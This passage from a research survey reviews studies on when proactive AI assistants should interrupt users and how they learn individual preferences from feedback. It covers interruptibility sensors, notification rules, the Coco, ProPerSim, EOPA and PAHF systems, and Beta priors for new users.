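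Another approach is to wait for a gap in the work. Earlier experiments had found that interruptions do less harm between two units of a task than in the middle of one. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tried to detect these gaps, or breakpoints, without knowing what the task was. They recorded six people for about an hour each as they edited documents, worked on images or wrote programs. Twenty-four observers watched the recordings and marked three sizes of breakpoint: coarse (turning to an unrelated activity), medium (opening another document) and fine (moving to another paragraph). The researchers kept the 445 that enough observers agreed on. One model distinguished coarse breakpoints from other moments with 87.1% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Three others, one for each kind of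 work, classified moments as medium breakpoints, fine breakpoints or neither with 69% to 76% accuracy.

The 87.1% comes from a test in which half the cases were coarse breakpoints. Coarse breakpoints are much rarer in real work, with about 70 in the recordings' 2,306 ten-second slices. The model caught 90% of the coarse breakpoints in the test and wrongly flagged 16% of the other cases. At those rates, it would flag about 410 slices in the recordings, and only about 63 of them (15%) would be coarse breakpoints. The true share may be higher, because the test included smaller breakpoints that are easy to mistake for coarse ones.

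Outside observers may also see breaks where the person felt none. When the six marked their own recordings, the coarse model matched their marks 76.5% of the time on average. The other models' agreement ranged from 86% for one image editor to 14% for one programmer.

Waiting for a breakpoint is practical because breakpoints are frequent. After a fine breakpoint, the next fine one came about two minutes later on average, and the next coarse one about seven minutes later. If a message can't wait seven minutes, the assistant has to deliver it at a finer breakpoint.

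### Rules that a phone user can read

Phones made labels easier to collect, since people click or dismiss notifications all day. In *PrefMiner*, Mehrotra, Hendley and Musolesi (2016) used these reactions to learn which notifications a person wants and where, rather than the best moment to deliver them. In their view, research on timing hadn't settled what to do with a notification that arrives at a bad time, and some notifications are unwelcome at any time.

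PrefMiner groups each app's notifications by the words in their titles and records whether the user is at home, at work or elsewhere. It looks for combinations of group and location in which the user nearly always dismisses the notifications, and turns these into rules. A rule's confidence is the share of matching notifications that the user dismissed, and its support is how common the pattern is among all notifications. PrefMiner shows the user each rule in plain words, such as "stop notifications from Facebook that contain 'candy' and 'crush'", and applies it only if the user agrees.

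The researchers first tested the method on 11,185 notifications from 18 people. The type of notification and the user's location together predicted dismissals best, and adding the time of day or physical activity didn't help. Rules with at least 70% confidence identified 42% of the dismissed notifications, and 84% of their predictions were correct. At 80% confidence, the rules identified about 35%, and more than 90% of their predictions were correct. By the threshold rule, requiring 80% confidence means treating hiding a wanted notification as four times as bad as showing an unwanted one.

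Sixteen people then used the app for 15 days. It proposed 179 rules, and they accepted 102 (57%). The accepted rules hid about 12 of the 71 notifications each person received a day, and 46% of those the person would otherwise have had to dismiss. The paper reports 100% precision, but only because it counts every notification hidden by an accepted rule as correctly hidden.

Users rejected 77 rules drawn from their own behaviour, so consistently dismissing notifications doesn't prove that someone wants them to stop. A person may swipe away "See you at 7pm" because reading it was enough. PrefMiner tries to allow for this by exempting any app whose notifications the user never clicks, such as an alarm clock or a battery warning, but this also exempts apps that send only junk.

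### One model for everyone or one for each person

Horvitz and Apacible also tested their models on people who had not supplied the data. The table shows the share of slices for which each model predicted the correct state.

| Training data | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest state) | 53% | 37% |
| The other person's | 32% | 28% |
| Three people's, including the person tested | 55% | 66% |
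| The person's own | 73% | 64% |

A model trained on one other person's data did worse than guessing. The pooled model did as well as a personal model for the second person but barely beat guessing for the first. It had also trained on data from the people it was tested on, so its scores don't show how well it would work for someone new.

Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), compared a general model with separate models for three kinds of worker. This time they used real sensors, placed in the offices of ten employees at a corporate research laboratory, and collected 975 spoken ratings. The general model distinguished 5s from other ratings with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for always answering "not a 5". The separate models were 87.7% accurate for the two managers, 81.1% for the five researchers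 and 80.1% for the three interns. Their overall accuracy was 82.3%, only 2.8 percentage points higher than the general model's.

The separate models did better because the signs of being busy differed between the groups. The best sign for the managers was a phone off its hook. The researchers spent much of their time programming, and they were less interruptible when moving the mouse in their programming software. The interns shared offices, where the microphone might pick up someone else's voice, so their model counted only long stretches of talk. People whose signs of being busy are unusual probably gain most from a model of their own, because a pooled model learns the common signs.

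Accuracy also overstates how well the general model performs here. Of the 292 moments that people rated 5, the worst times to interrupt, the model classified 157 as acceptable. An assistant that relied on it would have interrupted people at more than half of those moments.

Personal data takes time to collect. In the ten-person study, each person answered about 100 questions at intervals of 30 to 80 minutes, over around two weeks of work. Most of the improvement came from the first tenth of the training data, and after that accuracy rose slowly. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that used pop-ups to ask four colleagues at Microsoft whether they were busy, for several weeks. Personal models built from 470 and 789 cases were right 71% and 70% of the time, and those built from 1,449 and 2,365 cases 85% and 87%. More data probably helped, although the four did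 different jobs and one may have been easier to predict. PrefMiner became useful sooner because it didn't have to ask anything. In tests on past notifications, its rules began to filter on the third day, and those with 80% confidence had stabilized by the ninth.

### Timing in language-model assistants

A language model can judge when to interrupt by reading a record of the user's activity, but it has to read the record at every check, even when it stays silent. One desktop demonstration checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network instead. The network represents activity as a graph that links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so ten edits to one file all connect to the same node. From this graph, it predicts whether the assistant should speak up and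 which files matter. It has 1.16 million trainable parameters and takes 11 milliseconds per event. Its AUC for identifying events that called for help was 7 points higher than that of the best language model in the comparison.

The researchers then used the network to decide when 14 language models should make suggestions. F1 rose for all 14, by 16.7 points on average. This suggests that an assistant doesn't need a large model to decide when to act. But when the researchers let the language models make suggestions at every event and kept everything else the same, F1 fell by only 3.2 points on average, so most of the gain must come from the list of relevant files and the new prompt rather than from better timing.

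The labels came from the benchmark's data, not from users as they worked. An event counted as a good moment if the data contained a suggested task for it or a note that someone had accepted one. A reward model, which is trained to score outputs, judged the suggestions. Good moments outnumbered bad ones in the training data, which is unlikely to be true of a real working day. The network uses a cut-off of 0.5 for every user, so it would treat Ruth and Tom the same way.

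*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28,528 events from over 500 hours of real work on computers, mostly by students. It labels the moments when users turned to an AI tool, which happened in about a quarter of the events. These labels reflect the users' own choices, though a vision model had to identify them from screenshots.

Real requests for help come in clusters. A burstiness score, (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), measures this, where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The students scored 0.787, so σ was more than eight times μ. A language model deciding at the same points in time whether to ask for help scored 0.166, with σ only 1.4 times μ. Assistants trained on the language model's invented data will predict requests spread far more evenly than real ones. In the benchmark's tests, models trained on the real data predicted much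 better.

Opening a chatbot, like any request for help, doesn't prove that the person would have welcomed an earlier offer. And someone who struggles without asking is recorded in the data as not needing help. Such cases may be common. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* that when online surveys offer optional explanations, often fewer than 10% of respondents use them.

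Their own system tries to detect the struggle directly. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while a sensor measured their skin conductance, which rises with mental strain, and software tracked their mouse. A classifier trained for each person predicted when they needed help, adjusting its threshold during the session, and a language model then offered an explanation. The researchers compared this with versions whose threshold moved the wrong way or at random. With well-timed help, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of occasions when someone needed help but got none fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. The system asked users at each question whether they needed help. Their answers are the most direct evidence in any of the recent studies, though someone who has just read a useful explanation may be more likely to say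 they needed it.

The office studies treated strain as a reason not to interrupt, but here it is the cue to help. The two approaches are compatible because the explanations addressed the question the person was stuck on, whereas a message about next week's meeting would only have added to the load. Oh and colleagues similarly found that participants rejected help that competed with what they were doing. An assistant that detects strain therefore also has to work out whether its help would reduce that strain.

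### What labels and sensors cost

Asking people whether they can be interrupted interrupts them. One intern in the ten-person study found the questions so annoying that she had the sensors removed after 64 answers, and BusyBody's users called its pop-ups "somewhat annoying". People who hate interruptions are therefore likely to supply the least data. BusyBody also let users silence the questions for an hour or a day. They probably did so when they were busiest, which would remove from the data the moments that the model most needs to recognise.

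Researchers have labeled unanswered questions differently. Horvitz and colleagues counted an ignored question as "busy" if the person was using the computer or talking. In the ten-person study, Fogarty and colleagues did so only if the person was on the phone, and discarded the other ignored questions. A question that a programmer ignored while typing would therefore be labeled "busy" in the first data set and left out of the second.

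Habits also change. The model in the ten-person study relied partly on mouse movements in Microsoft Visual Studio, so it would lose that signal if a programmer switched to another editor. Mehrotra and colleagues had too few days of data to test whether their rules would keep up with such changes, and suggested learning only from the most recent days. That would also limit the harm from one-sided feedback, since users can't click a notification that a rule has hidden. If the system used only the last 14 days, the evidence for a rule would run out after two weeks and the notification would reappear for the user to judge again. Users would occasionally see a message they didn't want.

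Sensors intrude on privacy, and the most intrusive ones often add little accuracy, so many people could do without the microphone. Without the camera and microphone, the accuracy of Horvitz and Apacible's models fell only from 73% to 69% for one person and from 64% to 63% for the other. In the ten-person study, removing the microphone lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 81.6% for managers and from 81.1% to 78.9% for researchers, and made no difference for interns. The microphone helped most with managers because they talk so much at work.

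Current assistants, however, tend to read the screen, which reveals far more than a door sensor. Tang and colleagues took a screenshot every second. A vision model then looked for sensitive material, the volunteers decided what to keep, and a final set of rules caught any sensitive material that remained. That works for a data set, but a live assistant has to process the screen before anyone can review it. Running the timing model on the user's device reduces the exposure. PrefMiner finds its rules on the phone, and the graph network processes an event in 14 milliseconds on a laptop, using about 220 megabytes of memory. But when the network signals that it is time to speak, it passes the history of the user's activity to a language model, which for many people will run on a company's servers.

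## How feedback changes the assistant, and how quickly

Once an assistant has interpreted a reaction correctly, it still has to store what it learned where it will affect its next decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes three timescales. An answer, a rejection or an undo changes what the assistant believes about the current situation. The outcome of a task changes its estimate of how useful that kind of help is. Over many sessions, acceptance, trust and annoyance change its long-term picture of the person. The assistant has to do more than record these events. If Ruth's assistant notes that she dismissed a calendar suggestion on Monday but still steps in whenever p exceeds 0.5, its threshold for intervening hasn't changed.

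### Notes, prompts, weights and counts

Suppose Ruth doesn't want interruptions while she writes reports. Her assistant could store this in several ways:

- as a note, which it looks up when she opens a document
- as a rule in its instruction prompt, the text that a language model reads before every decision
- as a change to the model's weights, usually through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small extra set for each user
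- as counts of how often she welcomed help in each kind of situation

Researchers are also trying to shift a model's internal activations after each round of feedback, as in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026).

An assistant can use new notes, rules and counts in its next decision, but changing its weights takes a training run first. That doesn't necessarily take more examples, though. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. The agent kept notes and written procedures for ten people, retrained a personal LoRA after every task for another ten, and didn't adapt for the other ten. The researchers measured how many of each person's criteria the agent's first draft met. Notes raised the share from 81.7% to 85.4%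 for abstracts and from 77.0% to 86.9% for charts. LoRA raised it from 82.8% to 86.5% for abstracts and from 69.0% to 81.1% for charts. The study measured the quality of the work, not the level of initiative, but it is one of the few comparisons of the two methods with real people.

Notes use more tokens, because the model has to reread them every time. The agents with personal weights read 63% fewer tokens on abstracts and 88% fewer on charts. An assistant that relied on notes and checked the screen several times a minute would read the extra tokens at every check.

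Users can read and correct a note or a rule, but they can't open a set of weights and delete the part about report writing. Weights also make it harder for the assistant to tell what the user never said. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) gave a model the histories of 50 invented users, either by training a LoRA for each user or by letting the model look up passages. Deng asked about facts missing from the histories, such as whether a person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. The model correctly answered "no" 99% of the time when it could look up passages, and 8.7% of the time with personal weights. Part of the gap arose because only the lookup version was instructed to admit when it found nothing relevant. With a similar instruction, the version with personal weights reached 53%. Personal weights were better at imitating a user's writing style, although this advantage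 disappeared with a different base model.

When an assistant decides whether to act on its own, the dangerous false memory is of permission the user never gave. If Ruth has never said whether her assistant may cancel a client meeting, it should find no record of permission and ask her. Permissions therefore belong in notes or rules that the assistant can look up, even if her tone of voice is stored in the model's weights.

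Training weights for each user can also affect unrelated behaviour. In *User as Engram* (2026), training a LoRA on facts about a user made a small language model worse at predicting unrelated text for 17 of 20 users. Storing the facts in separate entries for each user had almost no effect on other text.

### How Coco learns from a working day

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from its user's reactions when to offer help. Its Observer Agent, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, watches the screen and makes these decisions.

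Coco collects screenshots over several seconds, together with the user's clicks and keystrokes, and drops images that barely differ from the last one it kept. Coco's Observer also receives its own recent observations and longer-term summaries of the user's habits. It writes down what is happening, what the user is probably trying to do, and whether help would justify an interruption.

**Decision.** If the answer is yes, a second model prepares the help, and a small pop-up describes the opportunity in a few words. The user sees the full suggestion only after clicking "Help me with this". Coco therefore mostly works at the *suggest* level and learns when to suggest.

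Coco counts a click on a pop-up as a success. It counts a dismissal as a failure, and does the same for a pop-up that disappears without a click, even if the user never saw it. Coco also counts its own silence as a mistake if the user asks for help when it had decided that no help was needed.

**Searching for missed opportunities.** Coco could drift towards silence if it relied only on users' reactions, because that feedback is one-sided. The model therefore rereads its record of the user's activity and looks for signs that help would have been welcome, such as the user repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. It must cite at least three separate observations and ignore one-off problems such as a typing error. It then looks for the earliest moment when the need was apparent, and relabels its silence there as a mistake if its confidence is at least 0.75.

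Suppose Ruth copies figures from a dozen emails into a spreadsheet by hand, then asks a chatbot to do the rest. Coco may infer that it should have offered after the third email. This is a guess, since she may have been checking the figures as she copied them. Shao and colleagues accept that the search finds possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences, and rely on the user's reactions to later offers to correct wrong guesses.

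Coco's model rewrites each mistaken observation to fit the corrected decision, then works through the examples in batches of eight. For each batch, it predicts the right decisions using its current rules, examines its errors and proposes up to eight changes, each adding, rewording or deleting a rule. The prompt holds at most 50 rules, and when it is full, Coco drops the less useful ones. Small revisions can start after the user has been inactive for a minute, while the full update waits for a longer break or for the user to switch observation off. Coco pauses the work whenever the user needs the model. An alternative version trains a personal LoRA on the same examples.

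### Ten people for a week

Ten people used the version with written rules for a week on their ordinary work. Nobody labelled the moments when Coco stayed silent, so Shao and colleagues calculated a proxy for F1. They counted a thumbs-up as a wanted suggestion, a thumbs-down or an unopened suggestion as an unwanted one, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten scored zero on the first day because Coco made no suggestion that they found helpful, but all six received helpful suggestions after it adapted.

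The participants' data stayed on their own machines, so the published examples of learned rules come from one author's week with Coco. By day 2, Coco had learned crude cues, treating a visible "TODO" as a chance to help and technical output as a reason to stay silent. By day 5, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when the user was scrolling through the document to check it. By day 7, it had learned a distinction that a settings menu would be unlikely to offer. The user welcomed help when writing something new but preferred to work alone when inserting material they had already verified.

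The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so it can't show how much of the gain came from learning. Changes in users' behavior can also raise the proxy. Suppose that on Monday Tom gives a thumbs-up to 5 suggestions, refuses 10 and makes 10 requests of his own. His proxy is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 10 + 10), or 0.33. If he makes only 2 requests on Friday because he has gone back to his usual chatbot, the proxy rises to 0.45, although Coco's suggestions are no better. People can also adapt to the assistant. One participant took up Coco's idea of generating quiz questions while she studied, used it repeatedly, and then found Coco better attuned to her. That may be a good result, but she had adapted to Coco as well as Coco to her.

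A gain from 0.199 to 0.515 is still large for one week, and users' habits alone don't easily explain the first-day zeros. Coco probably improved, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

Shao and colleagues also built a benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, from recordings of 108 long computer tasks. A language model played four personas and labelled whether each would want help at a given moment. People then checked the moments labelled "yes". With a nine-billion-parameter model, Coco's rules raised average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.047 to 0.249.

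The gains were mostly among personas who wanted a lot of help. The table shows the F1 score for each persona and the score an assistant would get by offering help at every moment, calculated from the benchmark's label counts.

| Persona | Moments when it wanted help | Before learning | With learned rules | Always offering help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands tasks over eagerly | 192 of 237 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
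| Automates repetitive work | 100 of 239 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wants occasional drafts to edit | 30 of 239 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Wants to learn, with help only when stuck | 10 of 285 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

An assistant that constantly offered help would have nearly as high an average F1 score as Coco, and a higher one for three of the four personas. Nobody would want that assistant, because its false-alarm rate is 1. The comparison mainly shows that F1 is a poor measure of restraint, but also that much of the measured improvement came from offering help more often. The persona who wanted the least help gained nothing from the learned rules. However, its test set had only ten moments when help was wanted, so even a real gain would be hard to detect.

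Rules learned from examples may be more useful for an assistant to store than a description of the user. Giving the nine-billion-parameter model the exact persona description that had produced the labels raised its average F1 to only 0.39, compared with 0.48 for the learned rules. A description such as "prefers drafts to edit" is accurate but doesn't specify what a model should do on a particular screen.

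### A fortnight with simulated users

*ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in a simulated home. A language model played 32 people with different personalities, routines and interests, and an assistant could make a suggestion every two and a half minutes of the simulated day. The learning assistant, ProPerAssistant, generated two options at a time, which could include saying nothing. The simulated person gave each option up to four points, one each for content, frequency, timing and manner, and the assistant recorded which scored higher. Each night it trained on 200 of these comparisons, drawn at random from all the days so far, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred option of each pair.

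The trained assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 over 14 days. It made about 24 suggestions an hour at first, one at every opportunity, and about six by the end. The share of its suggestions that earned at least three points rose from 51% to 72%. Assistants that didn't train but could read their past suggestions and scores improved little, so reading past feedback was not enough for this model to work out what to change.

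The rise comes partly from the assistant learning to stay quiet. The simulation makes this unusually easy to learn because the simulated user also rates the assistant's silence, which real people seldom do. Six suggestions an hour is still about ninety a day.

*Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ProPerAssistant again with the same 32 personas and a stricter measure. A language model marked in advance the moments when each persona would want the assistant to speak, choosing 1,814 out of 160,632, about four a day. ProPerAssistant, now with a much smaller language model, reached an F1 of 0.026, and about one in 73 of its suggestions came at a marked moment. The smaller model probably explains part of the drop, but the two results also measure different things. A suggestion can be pleasant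 enough to earn three points and still not be worth an interruption.

Their own system, EOPA, keeps counts. It divides the day into half-hour slots and each activity into stages, and for each combination it counts how often speaking and silence were right. It also groups activities with similar descriptions and keeps counts for those. Because most combinations start empty, it blends each count with the user's overall rate, r:

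(times speaking was right + 2.5 × r) / (all observations + 2.5).

Suppose Ruth wants help at 1% of moments overall. In a situation the assistant has never seen, its estimate of the probability that she wants help is 0.01. After one welcome suggestion, the estimate rises to 1.025 / 3.5, or 0.29. After three more moments when she wanted silence, it falls to 1.025 / 6.5, or 0.16. Early reactions change the estimate a lot, and later ones change it less as evidence accumulates. EOPA combines the estimates from the two kinds of count, giving more weight to those based on more observations, and speaks if the total exceeds a threshold.

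EOPA reached an F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the best system that wrote notes or rules for itself. Its average rose by 0.28 between the first three days and the second week, while no other system's average changed by more than 0.03. Updating took 0.39 seconds a day and needed no language model, but only a quarter of EOPA's suggestions came at the right moment.

The test favoured counting. The language model that marked the right moments first set how many interruptions each persona wanted in each hour, so the answers followed the time of day more regularly than they would on real days. Counts by time of day supplied most of the gain. EOPA also adjusts each user's threshold to maximise F1, so it learns when Ruth and Tom want help but not that an unwanted interruption is three times as bad for Ruth.

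### When the preference changes

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system built at Meta to keep up with users' changing preferences. Given a vague request such as "bring me my favourite drink", the agent searches its notes. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks one question and stores the answer. It then acts. If the user objects ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), it rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if none is close enough.

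The researchers compared PAHF with versions that had only one kind of feedback. Simulated users taught each agent their preferences and then tested it on new tasks without giving feedback. Next, the researchers changed the preferences and repeated both steps. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each agent got right.

| Agent | Household tasks, before the change | Household tasks, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
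|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks first, but ignores corrections | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Doesn't ask, but learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF: does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions before acting did worse after the user's preferences changed than an agent with no memory at all. Because it already had notes on what the user liked, it didn't ask again and kept serving the old drink. Asking helps when the agent lacks information, but only a correction after the fact can reveal that its information is out of date.

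Liang, Kruk and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are T tasks, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous task, each with m possible answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

K + γ × T × (1/m)^k.

Each change adds one mistake, and each question divides the remaining uncertainty by m, the number of possible answers. With 100 tasks, 20 of them ambiguous, two changes and one four-way question for each ambiguous task, the expression for mistakes comes to 2 + 20/4, or 7. Without corrections, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

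The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, always notice errors, and object in a way that identifies the right action. The last two assumptions fail most often at high initiative levels, where users may not know what the assistant has done. PAHF also has a side effect that the benchmarks don't measure. Once the agent has stored an answer, it stops asking, so learning Ruth's preferences also moves it from *ask first* to acting. Ruth may have told it which colleague to invite this time without agreeing that it should invite people without asking from then on.

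Other forms of storage adapt to changed preferences at different speeds. Coco can reword or delete a rule in a single update, though its 50-rule limit may push out a rule that matters only once a month. EOPA adapts more slowly because it relies on counts that never expire. If Ruth has welcomed help 20 times in some situation and then changes her mind, she must refuse it 58 times before EOPA's estimate falls below 0.25. ProPerAssistant's nightly training also adapts slowly. If a preference changed after two weeks, only about 13 of the next night's 200 examples would reflect it. The simulation didn't test such a change, since its personas' preferences stayed fixed. Giving recent days more weight would help both systems adapt faster, but they would also lose preferences that come up rarely.

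### How fast, and what limits the speed

The studies measure different things in different units, so their gains can't be ranked against one another. Comparing the studies does show how much feedback each system had.

| Study | Users | Unit of feedback | Amount per user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Coco in daily use | 10 real | Thumbs, unopened suggestions and requests | One week | F1 proxy from 0.20 to 0.52 |
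| Shao and colleagues, benchmark | 4 simulated | Yes-or-no label for a moment | 509 to 660 labels | F1 from 0.19 to 0.48, false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Kim and colleagues | 32 simulated | Scores for two options every 2.5 minutes | 14 days | Score from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 32 simulated | Yes-or-no label every 2.5 minutes | 14 days, about 5,000 labels | F1 up by 0.28 from days 1–3 to days 8–14 |
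| Liang, Kruk and colleagues, household tasks | 40 simulated | Answers and corrections | 30 tasks, repeated several times | 70.5% of tasks right, against 32.3% without memory |
| Wang, Gandhi and colleagues | 20 real, with adapting agents | Edits, messages and changed criteria | 20 tasks | 4 to 12 points more of the user's criteria met |

Only the first row measures how well an assistant learned when to step in with real people. The last row also involves real people, but it measures the quality of finished work.

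Learning one person's preferences is limited mainly by how few useful reactions that person gives, about a handful a day, and rarely by computing time. EOPA updates in under a second, and Coco fits its learning into breaks. Cursor can retrain its shared model every few hours because it has hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from. Suppose Tom accepts about 30% of a certain kind of suggestion, and his assistant has to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. It needs roughly 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1², or 84 reactions. At four suggestions a day, that takes three weeks. If his preferences differ across five kinds of task and the assistant learns each separately, it takes fifteen weeks.

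Coco seems to learn faster than this because it doesn't estimate rates. A language model infers a reason for a few dismissals and writes a general rule, which saves weeks if the reason is right. If Tom dismissed two suggestions about error messages because he was about to leave for lunch, a rule against interrupting him over technical output will be wrong. One-sided feedback may then keep the rule in place for a long time. An assistant can also generalize from little evidence in other ways, such as predicting which actions a user will permit from a few past decisions about other actions, but each adds an assumption that the user's later reactions have to correct if it is wrong.

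Missing feedback slows learning further. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by deleting part of the feedback at random. With half of the feedback left, EOPA's F1 fell from 0.30 to 0.26, and with a quarter left, it fell to 0.13. Most of the loss came from missed opportunities, as the system became more cautious. Real feedback, however, is missing mostly for the moments when the assistant stayed silent, so a simulation that deleted those labels first would be a harder and more realistic test.

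Assistants improve more when they can learn from more kinds of feedback. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues let an agent learn only from users' messages, its score rose by 1.1 points for abstracts and 1.6 for charts. When it could also learn from users' edits and their changes to plans and criteria, the gains were 4.1 and 9.2 points. An assistant that records only whether users accept or dismiss its suggestions therefore loses much of the information in their feedback.

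Speed also depends on what the person wants. In ProPerSim, the assistant reached about 3.8 out of 4 for a persona who liked simple creative prompts at regular times of day, but stayed near 2.5 for one who wanted analytical material between six and nine in the morning and reflective material after nine at night. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues found a similar split with real writers. Their agents learned more than 70% of what people taught them about terminology and surface form, but only 42% to 43% of what people taught them about how to frame a problem or which details a particular text needed. "Never email clients in my name" is closer to the first kind of lesson. Knowing when Ruth would rather handle a difficult client herself is closer to the second, and an assistant will probably need many more examples to learn it.

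## Starting with a new user

An assistant has little or no history to learn from with a new user, a period researchers call the cold start. Mistakes do the most damage then, because the person is still deciding whether to keep the assistant. Six of Coco's ten users got nothing helpful from it on the first day. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, people who have repeated bad experiences start to ignore suggestions or switch the feature off. Once they switch it off, the assistant gets no more feedback to help it improve.

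A bad first impression can also last after the errors stop. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated classifier that got 19 of them right. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among those who had studied entomology, trust was much lower when the errors came first, and it stayed low after the labels improved. The order made little difference to novices, who often couldn't spot the errors. Ruth knows her own calendar well, so if her assistant makes early mistakes with it, she will probably react like the people who had studied entomology.

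The decision rule can take this risk into account. Suppose a new user is equally likely to resemble Tom (c = 1) or Ruth (c = 3), and g is 1 for both. The average c is 2, so the assistant should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 2/3. Now suppose each unwanted action in the first week has a 5% chance of making the user switch the assistant off, and that keeping it would have been worth 40 to them. This adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 to c, so the average c becomes 4 and the threshold rises to 4/5. The threshold can come down as the user settles in.

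### A starting guess

Until a new user reacts to something, the assistant's best evidence is how other people behave. A population prior is a starting guess based on that behaviour. It has to specify how likely a new user is to accept a suggestion and how quickly the user's own reactions should change that estimate.

A Beta distribution does both with two numbers, which work like imaginary past reactions. Beta(8, 2) treats a new user as someone who has already accepted eight suggestions and refused two. The starting estimate is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, and the distribution implies that about 98% of people accept more than half of what they see. The assistant then adds real reactions to the imaginary ones:

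(8 + acceptances) / (10 + suggestions).

If Ruth accepts 3 of her first 10 suggestions, the estimate falls to 11/20, or 0.55, halfway between the prior's 0.8 and her own acceptance rate of 0.3. A Beta(0.8, 0.2) prior also starts at 0.8 but counts as only one imaginary reaction instead of ten, so the same ten suggestions would lower the estimate to 3.8/11, or about 0.35.

| Ruth's reactions so far | Estimate with Beta(8, 2) | Estimate with Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
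|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One refusal | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 3 of 10 accepted | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 30 of 100 accepted | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The sum of the two numbers is the prior's strength, which determines how quickly the assistant learns. After n reactions, the user's own acceptance rate has a weight of n / (n + strength). EOPA's formula has the same form, with a strength of 2.5, but it starts from the user's own overall rate rather than other people's.

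A weak prior lets the assistant learn faster, but it can also make the assistant stop offering suggestions to a user who wants them. Suppose the assistant keeps making suggestions as long as its estimate is at least 0.5. A user who wants none will see seven before it stops if the prior is strong, but only one if the prior is weak. With the weak prior, however, the assistant stops as soon as refusals outnumber acceptances, which could be after the first suggestion. It then stays silent, because it gets feedback only on suggestions it makes. For a user who would accept 80% of suggestions, the chance that the assistant ever stops is 25% with the weak prior, compared with about 1 in 16,000 with the strong one.

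### How much people differ

How strongly an assistant should hold its starting assumptions about a new user depends on how much people vary. If nearly everyone accepts between 70% and 90% of suggestions, a few refusals from a new user are probably due to chance. If some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing, the first refusal is strong evidence of which group the user belongs to.

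For a Beta distribution, the average acceptance rate m and the variance v of people's true rates determine the strength:

strength = m × (1 − m) / v − 1.

With an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the variance is 0.0144 and the strength is about 10, as in Beta(8, 2). With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.28, the strength is about 1, as in Beta(0.8, 0.2).

Users' recorded rates vary more than their true rates because luck also affects each record. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 but each user has seen only ten suggestions, the recorded rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.17. A system that put 0.17 into the formula would get a strength of 4.5 instead of 10 and would overreact to every new user's first refusals.

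*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) estimates, while the system is in use, how much to rely on other people's data. The method decides when a phone app should suggest a short walk. It models each person's response as a population value plus a personal deviation. Using empirical Bayes, it repeatedly re-estimates how much people vary, choosing the value that best explains everyone's reactions so far. Everyone gets nearly the same estimate if people respond alike, and each person's own data counts for more if they differ a lot.

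The researchers tried the method with ten people in a 90-day trial. The app had five chances a day to send a suggestion, or 450 per person, but the person was available at only about 23% of them. Estimates based on one person's data alone hardly changed from their starting values, while estimates that pooled data across people changed faster. Ten people are too few to show that the suggestions improved anyone's health, but the trial shows how little evidence an app can collect from each person in three months.

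### Groups, questions and defaults

A model that learns one average for all users can be wrong for all of them. Tomkins and colleagues simulated two groups of users. A walking suggestion was the best message at 75% of moments for the first group and 25% for the second. A model that treated everyone alike sent it 49% of the time to the first group and 46% to the second. Another method used a rough map of which users were similar and shared data mainly between those users. It sent the suggestion 57% and 35% of the time, which was closer to the best rate for both groups, even though the researchers had deliberately made the map partly wrong.

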